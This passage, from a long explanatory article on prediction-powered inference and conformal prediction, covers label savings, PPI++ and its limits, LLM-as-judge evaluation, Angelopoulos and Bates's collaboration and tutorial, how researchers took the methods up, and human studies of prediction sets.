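One application concerned chemical changes that cells make to proteins after building them. Biologists want to know whether these changes occur more often in disordered regions, the parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. An earlier study had answered this by using AlphaFold to predict which regions were disordered and treating the predictions as true.

Angelopoulos and colleagues used 10,803 data points from that study whose true labels were known. In each of 100 trials, they kept a random sample of the labels and hid the rest, so they could check the intervals against the full data. They estimated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the changes are more common in disordered regions. Treating AlphaFold's predictions as true considerably overestimated the ratio and gave an interval far too narrow to include the real value. Prediction-powered inference needed 316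 labels to establish that the ratio was above 1, compared with 799 when using labels alone.

That 60% saving was the largest of the six for which they counted labels. Classifying galaxies took 189 labels instead of 449, but estimating a gene's median activity took 764 instead of 900, a saving of only 15%.

The basic method also assumes that the model was trained on other data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if the same cases are used to train the model and correct it, its errors look smaller than they are and the intervals come out too narrow. A scientist without a ready-made model could train one on half the labels and correct it with the other half, but this wastes data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), by Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès, uses all the labels for both training and correction, but never corrects a model with cases it was trained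 on. In its experiments, the intervals were narrower and more stable than those from splitting the labels once.

### How new was it?

Prediction-powered inference estimates the mean with a formula almost fifty years older than the method's name. Survey statisticians often have some information on a whole population but true answers only for a sample. Claes Cassel, Carl-Erik Särndal and Jan Wretman studied the "difference estimator" for this situation in 1976, and Mozer's *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) explains how it matches prediction-powered inference. The formula also resembles one that James Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky developed for missing data in the 1990s.

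Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledged this in their 2023 paper, which identifies the mean estimator as the difference estimator and presents the method as a generalization of survey tools. They claimed that the method was new in extending to many other quantities, using any model trained elsewhere and making no assumptions about how good it is. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) went further and wrote that the survey techniques are limited to simple quantities and don't use machine learning. The claim about machine learning is too strong, since the original paper cited a 2017 review of survey estimation with modern prediction methods. For a plain average, the contribution was mainly to bring an old formula, with software to run it, to people with large models and few labels. The case for novelty is better for regression coefficients and other harder quantities.

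### When the predictions are poor or the labels few

Bad predictions can make the original method worse than ignoring the model. If the predictions in the example above were random guesses with the same spread, the errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the interval would extend 0.069 on either side, compared with 0.049 without the model. The original method also had to test a grid of candidate values for some quantities, which was impractical for regressions with more than two or three coefficients.

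PPI++ addressed both problems. It finds the estimate by a single optimization instead of a grid search, and it gives the predictions a weight λ:

estimate = (average of the labels) + λ × (average prediction on unlabelled cases − average prediction on labelled cases).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model's predictions. The best λ is the covariance of predictions and outcomes divided by the product of (1 + n/N) and the variance of the predictions. It is about 0.91 for the accurate model in the example and 0 for random guesses. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that the resulting intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data".

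That claim holds only in the limit of many labels, because the user has to estimate the best weight from the same scarce labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect exactly for outcomes and predictions that follow a normal distribution, with unlimited unlabelled cases. With n labels, PPI++ beats labels alone only when the correlation between outcomes and predictions exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.05 with 400. Useless predictions add only about 5% to the variance with 20 labels.

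A more serious problem is that PPI++ intervals can be misleading. The usual variance formula treats the estimated weight as if it were known, so the interval is always narrower than the classical one, even when the estimate is less accurate. On the AlphaFold data, where the correlation was 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that with 20 labels these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. Splitting the labels in half, and using each half to set the weight for the other, largely removed the problem, but it raises the correlation needed with 20 labels to 0.35. A scientist with several hundred labels and a decent model can mostly ignore these problems.

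*FAB-PPI* (2025) lets the user add a prior belief about how accurate the predictions are. Its intervals are shorter on average when the predictions are good, and they keep their coverage even if the prior is wrong.

### Evaluating AI models

Testing an AI model is another case of estimating a mean from costly labels. People can grade a few answers, and another model can grade many more. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) applied PPI++ to this problem. They tested five image classifiers on ImageNet, using each classifier's own confidence to predict whether it was right. The estimates were as precise as classical estimates that used about 50% more human labels.

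The gain was smaller for chatbots. Boyeau and his coauthors took about 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and had GPT-4o mini judge the same pairs. They estimated ratings for 20 models from a few of the human votes and all of the AI judgments. Adding the AI judgments improved the estimates as much as collecting 20% to 25% more human votes would have. With other AI judges, the gain was equivalent to 20% to 35% more votes.

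In a third test, on models that predict how mutations affect a protein, the original method did worse than using labels alone, while PPI++ did better. Boyeau and colleagues also found that with 500 labels, PPI++ did no worse than labels alone even when the predictions came from a very poor model. This fits the analysis by Mani and colleagues, because estimating the weight adds negligible error with that many labels.

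Researchers now often use language models as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the raw score is biased unless the judge is perfect, which can distort comparisons. For example, a judge that recognizes 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones would give a model with 80% true accuracy a score of 74%, and one with 30% accuracy a score of 34%. The paper corrects for this by estimating the judge's two error rates from human-labelled answers. This calculation differs from prediction-powered inference but has the same purpose. Papers from 2026 on the statistics of such judges, including *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, cite both the *Science* paper and PPI++.

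The basic correction works only if the human-labelled answers are a random sample of all the answers. If a company has people grade only the conversations that users complained about, it learns the judge's average error on those conversations, which may be quite different from its average error on the rest. Boyeau and colleagues derived a version that reweights the labelled cases when their mix of inputs differs from that of the rest, as the original paper had done for cases where the difference is known.

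## How did the two work together, and what did they change among machine learning researchers?

Angelopoulos and Bates wrote at least 16 papers together. Two of their coauthors have described how some of this work began, but neither has explained how the pair divided it. Angelopoulos and Bates's influence on other researchers is easier to trace, mostly through a free tutorial they wrote without other coauthors.

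### The authorship record

The publication list on Bates's website, which ends in 2024, has 38 papers, 16 of them with Angelopoulos. Jordan coauthored 11 of those 16. Malik coauthored four, and each of those four includes experiments on images.

In machine learning, the first-named author has usually done most of the work, unless the names are in alphabetical order. Angelopoulos and colleagues state in a footnote that the order is alphabetical in the paper on prediction-powered inference. The names on Learn then Test, Conformal Risk Control, the tutorial and the paper on decaying step sizes are alphabetical too, so Angelopoulos would come first on all five however much of the work he did. Of the other 11 papers, he comes first on five, Bates on one, and someone else on five.

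The first two papers both have a footnote declaring equal contribution. Angelopoulos is listed first on the RAPS paper, and Bates on the one about risk-controlling prediction sets, so they may have taken turns. The other four papers that list Angelopoulos first, in an order that isn't alphabetical, are about medical triage, recommendation systems, image reconstruction and privacy. This suggests that he led the applied work more often, though four papers are not much evidence.

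Their separate work also mixes theory and applications. Without Angelopoulos, Bates wrote about conformal tests for outliers with Candès, Lihua Lei, Romano and Sesia, and wrote three papers on quantile regression and online risk control with Shai Feldman and Romano. He also studied cross-validation, genetics, and hypothesis testing when the party supplying the evidence has its own interests. Angelopoulos moved towards evaluating language models. ML Anthology's list of his conference papers, *Angelopoulos, Anastasios Nikolas*, includes one on Chatbot Arena in 2024 and one in 2025 on leaderboards that adapt to the user's prompt. He kept proving theorems too, and wrote the 2026 paper on risk control for non-monotonic losses by himself.

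### What their coauthors recall

Clara Wong-Fannjiang, who led the paper on protein design, gives the fullest account in her Berkeley dissertation, *Toward Trustworthy Scientific Inquiry and Design with Machine Learning* (2023). She recalls that Jordan's reading group read a short series of papers on conformal prediction in 2020. She wanted to know how far to trust a model's predictions for newly designed proteins, and conversations with Angelopoulos and Bates led to the method for feedback covariate shift.

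That paper led to conversations with Tijana Zrnic about a different problem. Scientists were starting to use predictions as data. Wong-Fannjiang had been struck by two studies, one using AlphaFold's predicted protein structures and one using predicted gene activity in yeast. She says these inspired the question behind prediction-powered inference. So the question seems to have come from biology, and at least partly from her, rather than from a plan to extend conformal prediction.

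Prediction-powered inference is also a chapter of Zrnic's (2023) dissertation, *Prediction and Statistical Inference in Feedback Loops*. Both dissertations credit the coauthors jointly, and neither records who proved the theorems, wrote the code or ran the experiments.

In a 2026 interview, Frontier Systems' *Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena*, Angelopoulos says he chose Jordan and Malik as advisers because his undergraduate degree had left him short of foundations. He doesn't mention Bates. In *Beyond Conformal Prediction*, the notice for an earlier talk on Learn then Test, he described his field as theoretical machine learning with uses in vision and healthcare. Bates had trained as a statistician under Candès, but nothing in these accounts by either man or their coauthors confirms that Bates supplied the statistics and Angelopoulos the networks.

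### "A Gentle Introduction"

Angelopoulos and Bates first released the tutorial in July 2021. The journal version, *Conformal Prediction*, came out in *Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning* in March 2023.

Glenn Shafer and Vovk had published a tutorial on the subject in 2008, built around the online setting, in which examples arrive one at a time and the user learns each answer before making the next prediction. In their tutorial, Angelopoulos and Bates instead begin with something most machine learning researchers already have, a trained image classifier. They set aside about 500 labelled images and give the calibration step in a few lines of Python before stating the general theorem, with the proof in an appendix. Full conformal prediction, the original method, first appears in the sixth of seven chapters.

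The second chapter covers several scores, including APS and conformalized quantile regression. The code for conformalized quantile regression has three lines, which compute the scores, find the threshold, and widen or narrow the intervals. The line that finds the threshold is the same as in the code for APS, so a reader can see that moving from classification to regression changes the score and the form of the output, but not the calibration. Later chapters explain how to check coverage and what to do when the data shift.

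Each code sample has a notebook that runs the method on real data. One example flags toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. A pretrained model gives every comment a toxicity score, and the calibration set contains only harmless comments. With α = 0.1, the threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of their scores, so the system flags at most 10% of future harmless comments on average. The system caught 70% of the toxic comments.

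This guarantee limits the share of harmless comments that the system flags to 10%, but most of its flags could still be mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 comments were toxic, the system would catch about 35 of them, but it could also flag 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Nearly three quarters of its flags would then be wrong.

Another example forecasts temperatures over a period when the data change abruptly. Calibrating on only the most recent scores restored coverage soon after the change and worked better than calibrating on all past scores. Angelopoulos and Bates say they can't prove a coverage bound here, because nobody can measure how far the distribution has moved. They add that their method is not clearly the best for time series.

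Their tutorial is for people who want to use conformal prediction, while their later textbook with Rina Foygel Barber is for those who want to prove things about it. Cambridge University Press is to publish the textbook, and they revised the draft in March 2026. It reverses the tutorial's order of teaching by presenting split conformal prediction as a special case of the full method, then reinterprets conformal prediction in other ways, for example as a permutation test.

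The pair also made their research easy to try. Bates's list links to code for 11 of the 16 joint papers and to videos for four. The RAPS code wraps any classifier written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, so a researcher could test it without retraining the classifier.

### How researchers reacted

In July 2021 Angelopoulos and Bates helped organize a workshop on distribution-free uncertainty quantification at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who attended part of it, wrote on a statistics blog that Jordan said at a panel that uncertainty had long been a niche topic in machine learning and still was to some extent, but that this might be changing.

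In *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, Hullman used the new tutorial to explain conformal prediction to the blog's readers. At first the method seemed to her "almost too good to be true". She was most bothered that the score has no formal requirements, even though the usefulness of the sets depends on it, so she found the enthusiasm a little odd.

Answering questions in the comments, Angelopoulos agreed that the guarantee holds only on average, and suggested treating conformal methods as an "insurance policy" on top of a good estimate of uncertainty, not as a complete solution. One commenter replied that coverage alone is a weak property, and that nobody should use a black-box method to measure the uncertainty of a black-box model. Angelopoulos conceded the first point, noting that even a procedure that ignores the data can have valid coverage.

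The exchange shows that the tutorial reached an interested outsider within weeks, but it doesn't show that the tutorial made the subject easy. Another commenter, who had followed conformal prediction for a couple of years, still found it confusing after reading the post. Hullman found the older online formulation slightly clearer about what the guarantee means.

Angelopoulos wrote that many hundreds of people had submitted papers to the workshop or attended it, and that he hadn't known so many were interested. The tutorial came out the same month, so it can't have created that audience. The group's earlier papers and videos may have helped.

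Later signs of uptake are clearer, though they vary in how directly they point to Berkeley:

- **New scores.** Researchers who propose new scores for image classifiers still compare them with RAPS.
- **The older conformal community.** The specialist conformal prediction symposium that Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues founded in 2012 gave a best paper award to the pair's work on recommendation systems.
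- **Language models.** Victor Quach, Adam Fisch and colleagues built on Learn then Test in 2023 to decide when a language model has sampled enough answers for its set to include an acceptable one. One of their tests was writing radiology reports.
- **Engineering.** King's College London's *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* describes a way to limit how many unsafe designs an automated search tries. This is uptake of conformal prediction in general, since Isaac Gibbs and Candès at Stanford had introduced a leading online version in 2021.
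- **Statistics.** In August 2026 statisticians could take a half-day course, the American Statistical Association's *Towards Trustworthy Statistical Inference with Black-Box AI Predictions* (2026), on the problem that prediction-powered inference addresses.

These methods have spread more slowly in practice than in research. In late 2022, Angelopoulos and Bates wrote that hospitals had run early experiments but that real deployments were still to come. In 2024, they and a group of medical researchers introduced a method that sorts patients' scans into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied prediction-powered inference and related corrections to language models that grade other models. But statistical methods of this kind are still mostly at the research stage in generative AI, and few mainstream products use them.

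### Other explanations for the rise

Conformal prediction might well have spread without the Berkeley papers. Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had already brought it to American statisticians, including Angelopoulos and Bates. According to the tutorial, Vovk remembers Wasserman's involvement as a landmark for the field. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics later invited Lei to give a Medallion lecture, and its *Preview Jing Lei Medallion Lecture* (2024) lists conformal prediction among his main subjects.

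The Stanford group could also claim some credit. Candès and his coauthors produced conformalized quantile regression and APS, and RAPS is a modification of APS. Their work also had the most visible early use. On election night in November 2020, *The Washington Post* used conformalized quantile regression to put intervals around its estimates of the votes still to be counted. Romano (2025) said in a talk at the Technion that the newspaper used a newer version by John Cherian, Lenny Bronner and Candès in 2024. The 2020 forecast used a method from 2019 and did not draw on the RAPS paper, which had appeared only weeks earlier. The forecast showed that conformal prediction could work in public under pressure, but there is little evidence that it drew machine learning researchers to the subject.

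At MIT, Fisch and Tal Schuster were applying conformal methods to deep learning at about the same time as the Berkeley group. They used the methods to make large models more efficient and to make predictions from only a few examples. Fisch's doctoral thesis, *Conformal Methods for Efficient and Reliable Deep Learning* (2023), collected this work. Both men also wrote *Conformal Risk Control* with Angelopoulos, Bates and Lihua Lei, so by 2022 the two groups were no longer really rivals.

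Deep learning may be the strongest alternative explanation. Neural networks were accurate enough to deploy but often overconfident, and many researchers wanted a remedy. The same 2021 conference hosted another workshop, on uncertainty in deep learning, which was in its third year and had more than 100 posters, according to a co-organizer who commented on Hullman's post. IBM had released a toolkit for measuring uncertainty a couple of months before. The most widely used remedy at the time was Platt scaling, which adjusts a trained network's probabilities but has no formal guarantee. Bayesian neural networks required changing the model, and ensembles required training several copies. Split conformal prediction suited these researchers because it offers a guarantee without retraining.

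These explanations account for the interest better than for the form it took. Split conformal prediction had existed since 2002, and deep networks had been widespread since the early 2010s, yet in 2020 Angelopoulos and Bates could find only four papers that tested conformal methods on ImageNet. They connected the two fields with large experiments, reusable code and a tutorial in the vocabulary of machine learning. This work probably sped up growth in interest that had already begun, though by how much is a guess, and it shaped many newcomers' introduction to the method.

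### Do prediction sets help people decide?

A prediction set can contain the right answer 90% of the time and still not help the person who reads it. Some of the doubt comes from people who build these systems. John Cherian, who had worked on the *Post*'s 2024 election model, wrote that the guarantees of such methods often don't match what practitioners need. He wrote this in the abstract of a talk for the University of Chicago Data Science Institute, *John Cherian Stanford Statistics and DSI Joint Colloquium*.

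Experiments with people have given mixed results. In 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered randomized trial that showed some participants conformal sets and others fixed-size sets with the same coverage. The conformal sets made people more accurate. Since coverage was equal, the benefit presumably came from the conformal sets being short on easy questions and long on hard ones, so people could tell when to be careful.

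Dongping Zhang, Hullman and colleagues tested the idea in a large online experiment, also published in 2024. People labeled images with the help of conformal sets, the model's single best guess, or a fixed number of its top guesses. On easy images, conformal sets did no better than the simpler displays and sometimes did worse. They helped most on images unlike those the model had been trained on, especially when the sets were small.

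The two studies are compatible because Cresswell and colleagues compared two kinds of set, while Zhang and colleagues also included a single guess, which is hard to beat when the model is usually right. But the second result is awkward for the theory because people most needed the sets for unfamiliar images, and the coverage guarantee no longer holds for those images unless the calibration set contains similar ones.

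People can also ignore the set or misuse it. Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez studied this with 2,751 participants and found that people did better when they had to choose an answer from the set than when they were free to go outside it. But someone confined to sets with 90% coverage can be right at most 90% of the time, so the rule would make an expert who is already right 95% of the time less accurate. A hospital can't tell from coverage alone whether the sets help its doctors, so it would need to measure how well they do with and without them.

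### What the two have said about reliable AI

Bates has said less in public than Angelopoulos. According to a 2021 profile by the science outreach organization Wonderfest, he believes useful AI systems "will need to know what they don't know". In the paper on risk-controlling prediction sets, he and his coauthors considered whether to give up black-box models in important decisions. They thought such models would be used for some time anyway, and that the practical response was to stop them from failing silently.

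Angelopoulos has since shifted from guarantees to measurement. In the 2026 interview with Frontier Systems, he said that even now "nobody knows how to reliably deploy AI", and that a lack of measurement is part of the problem. He thinks the hardest thing to measure is how a model behaves after release, with real users and real tasks. As an example, he described a well-known company's model that does well on benchmarks but sometimes returns an empty file when a user asks it for a website.

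This is consistent with his earlier work, since a conformal guarantee also depends on labelled examples from the setting where the model will be used. But Angelopoulos now runs Arena, which sells this kind of measurement, and some of his claims for it are too strong. He said Arena provably can't be gamed the way a fixed test can, because users keep bringing new questions. New questions do prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but a company can still tune its model to please voters, who tend to prefer longer answers and dislike refusals. Arena adjusts its rankings for length and formatting, and Angelopoulos accepted that reasonable people can disagree about whether votes are the right measure. He also said Arena needs to monitor how many models are submitted, since the best of many attempts may have scored well by luck. Learn then Test deals with the same problem when a user searches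 over many settings.

He expects AI agents that work alone for long periods to become the main way people use AI, and thinks nobody has yet found the right way to evaluate them. An agent may take many steps and call on several models before a person sees the result. If that person gives it a thumbs down, the evaluator still has to work out which step went wrong.
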